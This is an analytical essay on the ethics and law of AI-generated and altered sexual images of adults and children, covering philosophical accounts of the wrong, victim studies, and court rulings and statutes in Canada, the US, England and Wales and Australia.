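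Damage to reputation is a simpler explanation of the wrong. It depends on what viewers believe, so the chance double can suffer it as badly as the woman in case 2. The philosopher Philip Brey lists both defamation and privacy as reasons to care about identifiable images. But Benn points out that a picture of an abused child doesn't portray the child as depraved, so defamation can't explain the wrong there. If the complaint were only that people will ridicule the victim, it would disappear once they learned to sympathise. Benn also rejects the privacy explanation, because a fake reveals nothing about the person's actual private life. The generated body in case 2, for example, won't show the woman's scar.

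Carl Öhman, another philosopher, argues that deepfake pornography is part of a system that degrades women as a group, and that a famous actress therefore has a stronger objection to a fake than a male politician would. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, focus more on the individual and describe such pornography as virtual domination of particular women. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, likewise treats the images as a means of exercising power over women and denies that the central harm is deceiving viewers. If Mahr is right, an "AI-generated" label would leave most of the harm in place.

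The group account is the only one of these that clearly covers case 6, because a pornographic picture of an invented woman can help degrade women as a class without wronging anyone in particular. But Kirkpatrick observes that a sexual fake of a rich, white, heterosexual man would also wrong him. He accepts that gender oppression can make the wrong worse, but thinks it can't fully explain it.

### A picture nobody else ever sees

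Öhman also devised a thought experiment that separates making a fake from sharing it. A woman posts ordinary pictures of herself online, and a man uses them to make a pornographic fake. She can never find out, and nobody else can see the fake or learn that it exists. Öhman believes most people would still think the man does something wrong.

Nobody's reputation suffers, no viewer is deceived, and she never feels distress. Kirkpatrick therefore looks for a wrong that doesn't depend on harm, like that of a trespasser who crosses someone's land without damaging anything. He argues that people have an interest in deciding who may do what with their image, and in being the only source of actions that appear to be theirs. These interests give them a right against others using their face or voice as raw material for generated performances. The man in the thought experiment violates that right as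 soon as he makes the picture.

An obvious objection is that such a right would prohibit too much. Kirkpatrick accepts that a customer may show a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, that a hobbyist may paint a celebrity from a photograph, and that private sexual fantasy wrongs nobody. He argues that a painter interprets the subject through skill and perception, whereas the software processes the subject's physical features to simulate her. A fantasy, unlike a file, exists only in someone's mind.

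That distinction leaves some hard cases. A gifted painter could use a public photograph to make a nude of the woman as convincing as an AI edit without violating this particular right. The man who describes a woman from memory puts none of her data into the software, but he doesn't draw her with his own skill either. Kirkpatrick also concedes that people who share the intuition about the unseen picture are at a stalemate with those who don't, so his argument explains the wrong to readers who already think the picture is wrong.

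Young (2026), in *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, extends the idea to interactive replicas. In one of his examples from *Star Trek*, an engineer has a computer simulate a colleague from her technical records and becomes attached to the simulation, which the colleague later discovers. Young argues that people have a presumptive claim against unauthorised replicas of this kind, whether or not the replica behaves as they would. The computer used the colleague's records, but much of the information in them was about her work.

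The table applies the main accounts to sexual versions of the five cases in which no caption names anyone. The philosophers don't discuss these exact cases, so the entries are inferences from their arguments.

| Where the wrong lies | Cases 2 and 3: made from her photograph | Case 4: model knows her face | Case 5: chance double | Case 6: resembles nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of consent (Benn) | Wrongs her | Wrongs her | Probably no wrong | No wrong, unless weak training links count |
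| Unwilling portrayal (de Ruiter) | Wrongs her if she would object | Wrongs her if she would object | Not covered | Not covered |
| Loss of authority (Kirkpatrick) | Wrongs her, even if unseen | Wrongs her, even if unseen | No wrong | No wrong |
| Damage to reputation (Brey) | Depends on viewers | Depends on viewers | Depends on viewers | None |
| Degradation of women (Öhman) | Affects women as a group | Affects women as a group | Affects women as a group | Affects women as a group |

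All the accounts treat cases 2 and 3 alike, so none gives a reason to care whether the software kept the original pixels. They differ on the chance double and the invented woman.

### Pointing to someone, and making versus sharing

*Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) sorts the harms of generated likenesses into seven groups, one of them sexual. It also introduces the term *indexical sufficiency*, which concerns whether an output points to a particular person clearly enough to count as that person's likeness. This differs from whether the output depends on that person. The chance double's picture may point clearly to her even though nothing of hers was used to make it. A face swap uses the anonymous performer's whole body, but viewers can't tell whose it is.

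The taxonomy also separates generating a likeness from distributing it. In the sexual group, some harms come only with distribution, but another begins when somebody makes the image. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, whose description the taxonomy uses, call that harm a violation of sexual privacy, meaning the exploitation of a person's sexual identity for someone else's gratification. This use of "privacy" avoids Benn's objection, because it doesn't require the picture to reveal a fact. The taxonomy also cites research on a tendency that affects invented women, which is that Stable Diffusion was 42% likely to return a sexualised picture of women, compared with 9% for men.

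### What people shown in these images report

*There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) reports on June 2024 interviews with 25 Australian adults about sexualised deepfakes. Fifteen were victims, 11 of them women, and ten had made or shared such images or threatened to. The victims described anxiety, depression, shame, and damage to their families and working lives. Earlier research had found the same harms among people whose real intimate images others had shared. Some of the 15 victims withdrew from social media and from gatherings, and several feared that a future employer would find the pictures.

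Only victims of fakes had the burden of proving that the image wasn't real. When one woman told her manager that an OnlyFans page he had found in her name was fake, he replied that he had thought it was a side job. Another woman's abuser sent her the fake pictures and insisted they showed her, adding that "no-one else will know if it's you or not". Victims also worried about having to explain the pictures to the police.

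Flynn and colleagues compared their interviews with published research, not with a comparison group of people shown in authentic images. The study can therefore identify a burden that fakes add, but it can't show whether fakes cause more or less distress overall. Their definition of the abuse includes both altered and entirely fabricated images, and their results don't separate the two.

A wholly synthetic picture might be harder to disprove than an edited one. A woman in case 2 may be able to find the clothed original, with the same pose and expression, and show it to her employer. The woman in case 4 has no original to find, and neither does the chance double. A rule that protects people only against edits rests on the opposite assumption. No study has yet tested whether synthetic pictures are harder to disprove. Victims may also not know how the picture was made, in which case the method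 can affect their distress only through what they believe about it.

Surveys don't fill the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said somebody had generated intimate images of them without consent. Flynn and colleagues cite studies of adults with rates from about 1.8% to 14.1%. For young people, they cite 6% of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in one survey and 36.3% of those aged 13 to 17 in another. They warn that differences in method make comparison difficult.

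*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) treats taking, creating, sharing and threatening to share intimate images as separate acts, and notes that most research has concentrated on sharing. Its creation category combines AI-generated and digitally altered images. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a research review, found that studies often count deepfakes together with ordinary photo editing or with the sharing of real images, which makes separate figures hard to extract. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) concludes that it is not yet clear whether child victims of AI-made images suffer distinct patterns of trauma.

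The perpetrators in the Australian interviews often treated making the images as a joke or an experiment. One said they hadn't considered the woman's side because they didn't expect the picture to get back to her. This assumes something like Öhman's condition that the victim can never find out, which real files rarely satisfy.

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* cites a survey by the child-safety organisation Thorn in which 84% of teenagers and young adults recognised that deepfake nudes cause real psychological, emotional and reputational harm to the people in them. But judgements vary with the victim. *Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy predicts judgements* presents two studies, in which 290 and 364 people rated incidents on 12 questions. The incidents differed in whether the victim was a celebrity and whether the maker shared the picture or kept it for sexual gratification.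 Flynn and colleagues describe a separate study in Australia, the United States and Britain, in which people judged male victims less harmed than female ones, and Black women less harmed than white or Asian women. Neither project tested whether people judge an edited photograph differently from a picture that a model generated without starting from a photograph.

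## Altered and fabricated sexual images of adults in law

The main accounts of how sexual images wrong the women they depict make no distinction between a photograph edited to make a woman appear naked and a new picture generated from that photograph. But a criminal court can convict people only of offences that a legislature has defined. If the definition covers only recordings, a fake may fall outside it however much it harms the woman shown. Two Canadian courts held that fakes fell outside an offence that took effect in 2015, and Parliament then rewrote it.

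### A trial about the word "recording"

The later of the two decisions is the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia's *R v MSK* (2026). The accused had gone to high school in Halifax with five women who knew him but were not his friends. Between November 2023 and February 2024 he took pictures of them from social media and used software, including Undress and Clothoff.io, to make the women appear naked. He sent one woman the altered pictures of herself, and sent the pictures of the other four to other people, including two of the complainants. All the pictures fall under case 2, with a real face and a generated body.

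The accused pleaded guilty to criminal harassment and to sending an obscene picture. He contested a third charge, distributing intimate images without consent, which carried up to five years in prison. The two sides agreed on the facts, including the nudity, so the trial concerned only the definition of an intimate image. Section 162.1 of the Criminal Code defined it as "a visual recording of a person" who was nude, exposing sexual parts of the body or engaged in explicit sexual activity. The person also had to have a reasonable expectation of privacy both when the recording was made and when the accused shared it.

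The prosecution relied on *R v Walsh*, in which Ontario's Court of Appeal held in 2021 that a FaceTime call was a visual recording, partly because the offence did not require the image to be replayable. The prosecution argued that if "recording" could include a live call, it could include a realistic fake that identified a real person. The defence replied that FaceTime works like earlier video, whereas a generative model creates content that no camera captured.

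The Crown also asked whether, since any alteration makes a picture partly false, an edit as small as a photoshopped fingernail would turn a real image into a fake and remove its legal protection. In 2013, before the offence existed, a government working group had warned that altered images "could provide an easy defence" if the definition was too narrow, and recommended that the offence should not require an unaltered image.

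Judge Bronwyn Duffy concluded that the women had an expectation of privacy both when the accused made the images and when he sent them, if the images were recordings at all. She applied factors from a Supreme Court voyeurism case, including consent, secrecy and the intimacy of the subject matter, and found that a person who posts an ordinary clothed photograph can reasonably expect others not to turn it into a nude. The court's idea of privacy was wider than the one Benn rejects as an explanation of the wrong. It included control over one's own image and freedom from unwanted attention.

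Duffy nevertheless acquitted the accused of the third charge on 9 March 2026. Parliament was then considering Bill C-16, which would add deepfakes to the definition, and Duffy saw little reason to add them if the definition already covered them. The Crown accepted that the bill did not help its case. Duffy also held that citizens must have fair notice of what is criminal, and that generative AI was too great a change for a court to read into the existing wording.

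Duffy held that the definition did not include a nude body generated entirely by AI and combined with a real, identifiable face, but she did not exclude every altered image. She left it to Parliament to decide how much alteration is too much. A genuine nude photograph edited only to change the color of one fingernail still shows the woman's own body, so the definition would probably have covered it.

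### Whose body the picture records

Justice Brian Puddington of the Ontario Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 2025 in *R v NK*. CP24's *Man accused of sharing fake nude image of wife* describes the case, in which an unknown man received photographs of the accused's wife through Snapchat. One showed her wearing only a bra, and Puddington did not consider it nude enough. In the other, somebody had digitally placed her head on a naked body that wasn't hers. Puddington ruled that this picture did not meet the definition "because it is not her nude body and, it is not her breasts". He called such conduct "morally reprehensible and, frankly, obscene" but not criminal. Kaur (2026), in *Our laws are a paper thin shield against AI deepfakes*, calls the case *R v Kapoor* and cites it as proof that the law was failing women.

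On Puddington's reading, if the body came from a photograph of another woman, the picture was a recording of that woman's nude body. Oddly, the offence might then have protected her, though nobody could recognise her, when it did not protect the recognisable wife. On Benn's account, both women would have a claim.

The law professor Suzie Dunn had anticipated these decisions in *Legal Definitions of Intimate Images in the Age of Sexual Deepfakes* (2024), which concluded that on a plain reading the offence covered only authentic images. Another law professor, Robert Diab, agreed about the plain reading but argued that courts need not follow it. Canada's Supreme Court has allowed departures from strict interpretation where a narrow reading would be arbitrary or defeat an offence's purpose. Diab compared a grainy but genuine nude photograph with a doctored one that looks convincing, and asked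 why sharing only the first should be a crime. He also warned that a man could doctor a nude photograph of his partner before posting it, then say that the body wasn't hers.

Diab's comparison is a good argument for treating the two pictures the same way. It doesn't rebut Duffy's point about fair notice, since Diab accepted that the ordinary meaning of the words excluded the fake. Diab's warning about evasion is strongest where the man replaces the woman's whole body, as in the Halifax case, because a picture in which he changes only a detail still records her. Dunn and Diab did agree that Canada's offence for images of children, which refers to a "representation" and not a "recording", already covered deepfakes.

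### From altered images to apparent ones

Some Canadian provinces had already widened the civil laws that let victims sue. British Columbia's statute covers a recording of a person "whether or not the image has been altered in any way". That wording clearly includes the undressed photograph in case 2. privacylawyer.ca's *Canada's new proposed law to outlaw explicit deepfakes* (2026) argues that the statute excludes purely synthetic images, such as the sexual pictures of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024. Those pictures apparently came from a model that had learned what she looks like, not from editing a particular photograph.

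Dunn thinks courts could and should count such pictures as altered, because a model needs original images of a person to imitate that person's appearance. But she sees a risk that they won't. She also points out that a victim might have to identify or produce the original, which would be difficult if the output resembles no single photograph. Manitoba avoided both problems in 2024 by covering images that falsely depict an identifiable person "in a reasonably convincing manner".

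Canada's criminal law now takes a similar approach. Bill C-16 received royal assent on 18 June 2026, and most of its provisions took effect on 18 July, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026). The law itself, the Government of Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026), keeps a definition for genuine recordings and adds a second for fakes. The second definition covers a visual representation made by any electronic or mechanical means, including AI software. It must show an identifiable person as nude, nearly nude, exposing their sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity, and be "likely to be mistaken for a visual recording of that person".

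The prosecution no longer has to prove an expectation of privacy when the image is fake. The maximum sentence has doubled to ten years. Threatening to share an intimate image, real or fake, is now also an offence. Making a fake of an adult and keeping it private is not an offence under this section.

A parliamentary committee added the words "nearly nude" and the mention of AI software. Tech Newsday's *Canada tightens proposed deepfake law to cover 'nearly nude' AI images* reports that the Bloc Québécois MP Rhéal Fortin objected to "nearly nude" as too imprecise. The phrase may cover pictures like the one of the wife in her bra, but courts will have to decide how much clothing a person can be wearing and still count as "nearly nude". Before these amendments, privacylawyer.ca warned that the bill's defence for sharing that serves "the public good" might not protect tasteless political satire,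 so a court could strike the provision down for restricting free expression.

### Laws that depend on the ingredients

In several American states, legal protection depends on what was used to make the picture. Mohlin (2025), in *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms*, compares their definitions and finds that Iowa and Virginia protect a person whose image was used to create, adapt or modify the sexual picture. This is close to the dependence measure. It covers both the undressed photograph in case 2 and the new picture in case 3, which contains none of the original pixels.

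Case 4 is harder. Under Mohlin's interpretation, an AI-generated picture satisfies these laws if the model's training data contains the required image. If the model was fine-tuned on the woman's photographs, a prosecutor could show this by comparing it with the base model. For a large general model, training-data attribution gives much weaker evidence. A man who describes a woman to the software from memory may not use any image of her.

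New York's definition instead covers "digitization", meaning the realistic alteration of an image using pictures of someone other than the person shown, or computer-generated images. This includes putting a woman's head on another person's body or on a generated one. A picture generated from a text prompt fits less well, because there may be no original image that was altered. Vermont copied the definition but also allows the added material to come from images of the victim. Hawaii refers to a "composite fictitious person", which Mohlin thinks probably requires pictures of both the victim and somebody else. On that reading, the law might not cover an app that generates the body.

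An earlier New York case involved more than a dozen women who discovered fake sexual videos of themselves between 2019 and 2021. Patrick Carey, a former classmate, had put their faces onto pornographic videos and posted the results with the women's full names, addresses and phone numbers. Mohlin explains that New York then had no offence for such fakes of adults, and that prosecutors could use the law on child abuse images only because they found one video of an underage victim.

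Naming a technology in a law can narrow what the law covers. Delaware's offence mentions "other digital technology" alongside generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that diffusion models have largely replaced. Mohlin warns that a court might limit the general phrase to similar methods and exclude ordinary photo editing. Indiana's wording is broad enough to avoid this problem, but it would also cover a digital version of David Levine's 1984 cartoon of a naked Henry Kissinger having sex with the globe. A law that applies regardless of how a picture was made therefore needs another way to exclude cartoons, and most recent laws do this by requiring the picture to look realistic.

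### Laws that cover both methods

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images online without consent, including "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate picture of an identifiable individual created with software, AI or other technological means, including by altering an authentic picture. It must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of that individual to a reasonable person viewing it as a whole. Because the definition covers both edited and wholly synthetic pictures, prosecutors don't have to find an original. If the victim is an adult, they must also show that the publication caused harm or that the publisher intended it to.

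James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. According to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, and harassed his victims by telephone, text message and online posts. ABA Journal's *Man who generated sexually explicit deepfakes may be first convicted* lists three charges: cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he received 15 years in prison. Investigators had found over 3,000 abuse images on his devices, some real and others made with AI.

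That sentence is weak evidence of how severely courts will punish a forgery of an adult on its own, for which the Act's maximum is two years. Strahler pleaded guilty, so the court also didn't have to decide the limits of the definition. Prosecutors have also used the Act against a website. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States seizes domain names publishing nude digital forgeries* announced the seizure of CFAKE.com, which published sexual fakes of famous women.

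In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share a photograph or film that shows or appears to show another person in an intimate state, without that person's consent. Computer-made images that look like photographs count. The Provincial Court of Nova Scotia noted that this law did not prohibit making such images, and that Essex Police had reported a man jailed under it for sharing deepfakes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating a realistic intimate fake of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one. The creation offence took effect in February 2026 and applies even if the maker never shows the image to anyone. The man in Öhman's thought experiment, who makes a fake that nobody else will ever see, would therefore commit an offence in England and Wales but not under Canada's intimate-image law.

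Australia's 2024 amendment to its federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to send sexual material that depicts, or appears to depict, an adult who has not consented. The offence covers both unaltered material and material created or altered with technology. The maximum sentence is six years, or seven if the sender also created or altered the material. The offence does not cover making a picture without sending it, although state laws may apply.

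The table compares the main wordings. In every case, the picture is sexual, someone shared it without consent and no caption names anyone. Case 1 is a real private nude that somebody brightened, and case 4 comes from a model fine-tuned on the woman's photographs. The entries are inferences from the wording, except for case 2 under Canada's old law.

| Operative word | Where | 1. Brightened | 2. Undressed | 3. New picture from her photograph | 4. Model knows her face | 5. Chance double | 6. Resembles nobody |
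|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Canada before July 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Alter | British Columbia (civil law) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| Create, using her image | Iowa, Virginia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Appear | Canada since July 2026, US federal law, England and Wales, Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |

### What the newer laws leave uncertain

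The newer laws depend on whether a real person is identifiable and whether the picture looks like a genuine recording, rather than on traceability. Anyone can judge both from the finished picture, which helps a victim who doesn't know which app made it or whether a photograph of her was involved. But relying on likeness can also connect a picture to a woman it resembles only by accident.

Canada's new definition requires a picture that "shows an identifiable person". If it is enough that viewers recognise someone, a picture of an invented woman also shows a real woman who happens to look like her. It doesn't show the real woman if the picture must be of her in a stricter sense, which Putnam's ant suggests resemblance alone does not satisfy. The accused's state of mind may settle many of these cases, because the offence requires the person who shares the picture to know that the woman did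 not consent, or to be reckless about whether she did. Someone who had never heard of the real woman would be hard to convict. A colleague who sent the picture round the office because it looked like her would have a much weaker defence.

An invented nude falsely captioned with a teacher's name raises a similar difficulty. The Canadian working group suggested in 2013 that text could help establish who was depicted, but a court might still decide that the picture itself doesn't show the teacher. The American definition requires the person's face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic to be displayed in connection with the picture, so a name alone may not be enough.

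The realism requirement also leaves room for dispute over whether labelling an image as fake avoids liability. Louisiana excludes recordings with a clear, continuous notice that the events are not real, while in Florida a disclaimer is no defence. The Take It Down Act doesn't mention labels. Mohlin infers that it probably allows a disclaimer defence, because its drafters copied the definition from an earlier bill but left out a clause making labels irrelevant. The omission is reasonable evidence of what they intended, but a court could still decide that a notice beside a picture doesn't make the picture itself distinguishable from a real one.

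Such a defence would not address much of the harm. Dunn cites an American study by Kugler and Pace in which participants rated sharing sexual deepfakes as highly blameworthy even when they were clearly labelled as fake. She also describes images that a strict realism test could miss, such as a lifelike sex scene set in outer space, a video with small glitches, or an image with the shiny look common in AI pictures. She would have the law cover all of these if the person is identifiable and the image is clearly realistic, but would exclude crude drawings. The exact wording of a law may matter here, because a slightly glitchy fake can be "likely to be mistaken" for a recording, as Canada requires, without being "indistinguishable" from one, as US federal law requires.

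### The English privacy claim

In England a victim can also sue for misuse of private information, a civil wrong that the House of Lords recognised in *Campbell v MGN* in 2004. She must show a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. The court then weighs her privacy against the publisher's freedom of expression. The claim doesn't depend on a statutory definition of an image, so a judge need not decide whether a picture is a recording, an alteration or a new creation.

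In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), a case about a book by a singer's former friend, the Court of Appeal held that information can be private whether it is true or false. This helps the woman in cases 2, 3 and 4 answer the obvious objection that a generated body contains no private information about her, but applying the principle to a wholly invented body would extend it beyond disputed details in a memoir. Duffy's finding that people can expect others not to turn their clothed photographs into nudes could support that extension. However, the finding does not bind English courts, and it fits case 2 better than a picture made without any photograph.

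Suing is also slow and expensive. Mohlin adds that it often retraumatises victims and that a defendant may have no money to pay damages. But an English court can order a defendant to stop publishing the picture. The Canadian law professor Emily Laidlaw told CP24 that many people don't want a criminal case and "just want it quickly taken down".

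## Images of child sexual abuse: real, altered and invented children

Liability under the newer laws on fake sexual images of adults mostly depends on whether a picture looks like a genuine recording of a real person. American law on sexual images of children can't rely on appearance in the same way, because the First Amendment protects some pictures that look real but involve no actual child. A prison sentence can therefore depend on whether and how a picture can be traced to a real child. US statutes call this material child pornography, but many courts and child-protection bodies now prefer the term child sexual abuse material, or CSAM.

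### Harm in the making and in the circulation

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a New York law against selling sexual films and photographs of children under 16, whether or not they were legally obscene. Under the Court's 1973 test, a work is obscene if it appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious value. The test does not depend on whether anyone suffered when the work was made. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, gives the example of a journalist's photograph of a soldier abusing a child in a war zone. Such a photograph records real abuse but might not be obscene.

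The Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. Clifford Laverne Mecham, Jr* (2020) sets out the five reasons the Supreme Court gave in *Ferber*. First, the state has a compelling interest in children's physical and psychological wellbeing. Second, circulating a film of the abuse compounds it, because the film is a permanent record. Third, banning sales removes a financial motive for making more. Fourth, such films have little or no value as expression. Fifth, the Court had already denied constitutional protection to other kinds of harmful speech, such as some libel. The second reason also underlies later claims under *Paroline v. United States* (2014) for restitution from people who possess a victim's images.

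The Court extended this reasoning to private possession in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990). It had held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state may not punish people for keeping obscene films at home. The Court said Ohio's law was different because it aimed to protect the children in the pictures and destroy the market for such images, whereas Georgia had tried to control what people put into their own minds.

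### Pictures of children who do not exist

In 1996 Congress, worried about computer graphics, widened the definition of child pornography to cover any sexually explicit picture that "appears to be" of a minor. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck those words down. It held that *Ferber* depended on how the material was made, and that a wholly virtual picture "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The Court also feared that the law threatened serious work about teenage sexuality and the abuse of children, themes found in literature since at least *Romeo and Juliet*.

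The 1996 law had a separate provision for morphed images, which combine a real child's likeness with sexual content in which that child took no part. The Court didn't rule on this provision because nobody had challenged it, but it remarked that morphed images affect real children and so are more like the films in *Ferber* than wholly virtual pictures are.

Congress responded in 2003 by replacing "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from". Pfefferkorn finds the new wording hard to tell apart from the wording the Court had rejected, and when she wrote in 2024, no court had ruled on whether it was constitutional. In 2003 Congress also created a child obscenity offence, section 1466A, which doesn't require the child to exist and covers even drawings, if they are obscene. In March 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) asked the Supreme Court to review Eddie Seaton's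 conviction over a hand-drawn cartoon.

Prosecutors long preferred the child pornography statute, perhaps because it didn't require them to prove obscenity. Pfefferkorn counted 7,475 federal decisions citing that statute by December 2023, and 138 citing section 1466A. Kinsley (2026) finds in *The Myth Revisited* that federal obscenity cases against producers of adult pornography have almost disappeared, and that prosecutors now use obscenity law mainly to add charges in child pornography cases.

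### A real child's face on an adult's body

The federal appeals courts, known as circuits, disagreed on the question that the Supreme Court left open in 2002. The Second Circuit in *United States v. Hotaling* (2011) and the Sixth in *Doe v. Boland* (2012) held that the First Amendment doesn't protect morphed images of children. Both relied on the damage to the reputation and emotional wellbeing of the child whose face appears. The Sixth Circuit added that a ban on such images doesn't threaten works like *Romeo and Juliet*, since a film-maker doesn't need to put an identifiable child's face on somebody else's body.

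The Eighth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), where the defendant had put a girl's face on an adult's body. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court had refused to exclude videos of animal cruelty from First Amendment protection, explaining that child pornography was a special case because its market was "intrinsically related" to the underlying abuse. The Eighth Circuit concluded that a picture loses protection only if it depicts the abuse of a child, though not necessarily the child whose face it shows. It had earlier denied protection to an image that combined one child's face with another child's abused body. The court still upheld Anderson's conviction for distributing the picture, because protecting the girl was a compelling enough reason to restrict even protected speech.

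Clifford Mecham made the same argument in the Fifth Circuit. A computer technician had found thousands of pictures in which Mecham had put the faces of his four granddaughters on the bodies of adults. He was convicted of possessing child pornography, and the court upheld the conviction. The judges thought a passing remark in a case about animals could not overturn decades of concern for children's reputations and feelings. They also pointed out that Mecham's rule would undermine ordinary prosecutions. A man who hides a camera in a bathroom to film his stepdaughters may record no sexual act, but courts have long treated such recordings as child pornography. Benn makes a similar point in her philosophical argument about indecent photographs of children.

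Mecham did win on his sentence. Federal sentencing guidelines add four levels to an offence if the material portrays sadistic or masochistic conduct. This increase had raised his recommended range from 63–78 months to 97–121, and the trial judge had given him 97. In the Fifth Circuit, the increase applies only if a reasonable viewer would think the person shown was suffering physical or emotional pain when the image was made. If later distress counted, the increase would apply to nearly every case, because most victims suffer on learning that the images exist. Mecham's granddaughters were not present, and the bodies plainly belonged to adults, so the court sent the case back for a new sentence. It noted that a morphed image could still qualify if, for example, the body was a young child's or the adult was forcibly restrained.

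The distress of being shown in such a picture was therefore enough to convict Mecham, but only pain at the time of production could justify the longer sentence. The circuits' disagreement matters more for people who keep morphed images private than for people who share them, since Anderson, who had shared one, also lost his case. Pfefferkorn reads the child pornography statute as not covering simple possession of a morphed image, but possession was the only charge against Mecham. The Fifth Circuit left open whether *Stanley* might protect someone who only keeps morphed images at home, because Mecham hadn't raised the point.

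The law on morphed images requires an "identifiable minor", meaning someone who is recognisable as an actual person and who was under 18 when the picture was made or whose childhood image was used to make it. If an AI tool makes a woman look like a child, she may meet neither age condition. The Justice Department (2026) reports that a federal jury in Springfield convicted a man named Koppenhaver who had used an image-generation website to depict female celebrities as abused minors. Prosecutors treated those pictures as obscene and used the child pornography charge only for images of real children.

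### United States v. Anderegg

Under obscenity law, prosecutors need not prove that a child is real, but defendants can invoke the right to keep obscene material at home. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), decided on 25 August, the Seventh Circuit became the first appeals court to apply that right to realistic AI images of invented children. Investigators found Anderegg, a software engineer, after Meta reported that an Instagram account had sent such images to a minor. The government said he had made hundreds of pictures on his laptop by prompting Stable Diffusion. It conceded that the images in the charges did not depict an actual child and could not be linked to one.

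Anderegg was charged with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to a child under 16. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. All three appeal judges agreed with the dismissal. *Stanley* protects possession of obscene material at home. *Osborne* makes an exception for images of real children, because those children need protection, but under *Free Speech Coalition* that reason doesn't apply to children who don't exist. Unless the government could offer another compelling reason, Anderegg's possession was protected.

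The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet, so the charge concerned interstate commerce as well as private possession. The court replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the commerce requirement serves mainly to give Congress power over the crime. The government had also conceded that it would rely solely on his possession of the images at home. It then argued that *Stanley* covers only pornography of adults, but the court found that the earlier decision rested on where the material was, regardless of what it showed.

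The Supreme Court had already rejected the government's remaining arguments in 2002. The government said that abusers could use the images to groom children, and the Seventh Circuit accepted that abusers do use obscene images this way. But the Supreme Court had held that the government can't ban speech because it raises the chance of a crime at some indefinite future time. The government also said that the images might make sex with children seem normal. The Supreme Court had asked for a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to actual abuse, and the Seventh Circuit found that the government had only repeated its earlier argument.

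The judges reviewed some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. A federal study from 2021 found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. An earlier study by the same agency reported that, according to most research, viewing such material doesn't by itself cause people to commit sex offences. Neither finding isolates the effect of invented images.

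The government next claimed that a ban would shrink the market for images of real children. In 2002 the Supreme Court had called this implausible, reasoning that few producers would risk prison for abusing a child if a computer image sold equally well. Lastly, the government argued that AI images are now so realistic that prosecutors may struggle to prove that a picture shows a real child, and that police may waste time searching for children who don't exist. The court answered that the Supreme Court had refused to let the government suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech. The judges admitted to "some misgivings" about applying a 2002 decision to current technology, but said only the Supreme Court could change it.

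The production, distribution and transfer charges remain. The appeal didn't concern them, so the court didn't decide whether the government may punish someone for producing at home an image that he may lawfully keep there. *Stanley* also doesn't give anyone a right to buy, import or transport obscene material. Pfefferkorn had concluded in 2024 that the law can cover obscene images downloaded from the internet or generated on a company's servers. On that view, two people with identical files could be in different legal positions because only one of them ran the model on their own computer.

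In a concurrence that Judge Joshua Kolar joined, Judge John Lee, who also wrote the opinion, asked the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises (Law.co, *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026). Lee recalled that Justice Clarence Thomas had foreseen the problem in 2002, when he suggested that a limited ban on lawful images might become justified if technology made it impossible to prosecute unlawful ones. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) also argued in November that the ruling shows the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. No report of a rehearing or a petition to the Supreme Court had appeared by early December 2026.

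### Whether training data makes every output traceable

Lee also raised an argument that the government had not made. If a model learned from images of real abuse, its pictures of invented children may depend on real victims, and demand for training data might encourage people to produce more images of real abuse.

Pfefferkorn, who had already examined this possibility, thinks the government can probably ban sexual images of children, even invented children, if the model that made them was trained on photographs of abuse. Copying those photographs into a training set recirculates them, which harms the victims again. If people traded abuse images to train models, the trade could also give abusers a reason to make more. Both points come directly from *Ferber*.

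The argument is hard to limit. Researchers found links to at least 1,000 known abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion captioned image links that developers had used to train popular image generators. If the slightest causal connection were enough, landscapes and adult pornography from those generators would also be traceable to abused children. Pfefferkorn doubts that the First Amendment would allow prosecution over images that have no visible connection to children or sex.

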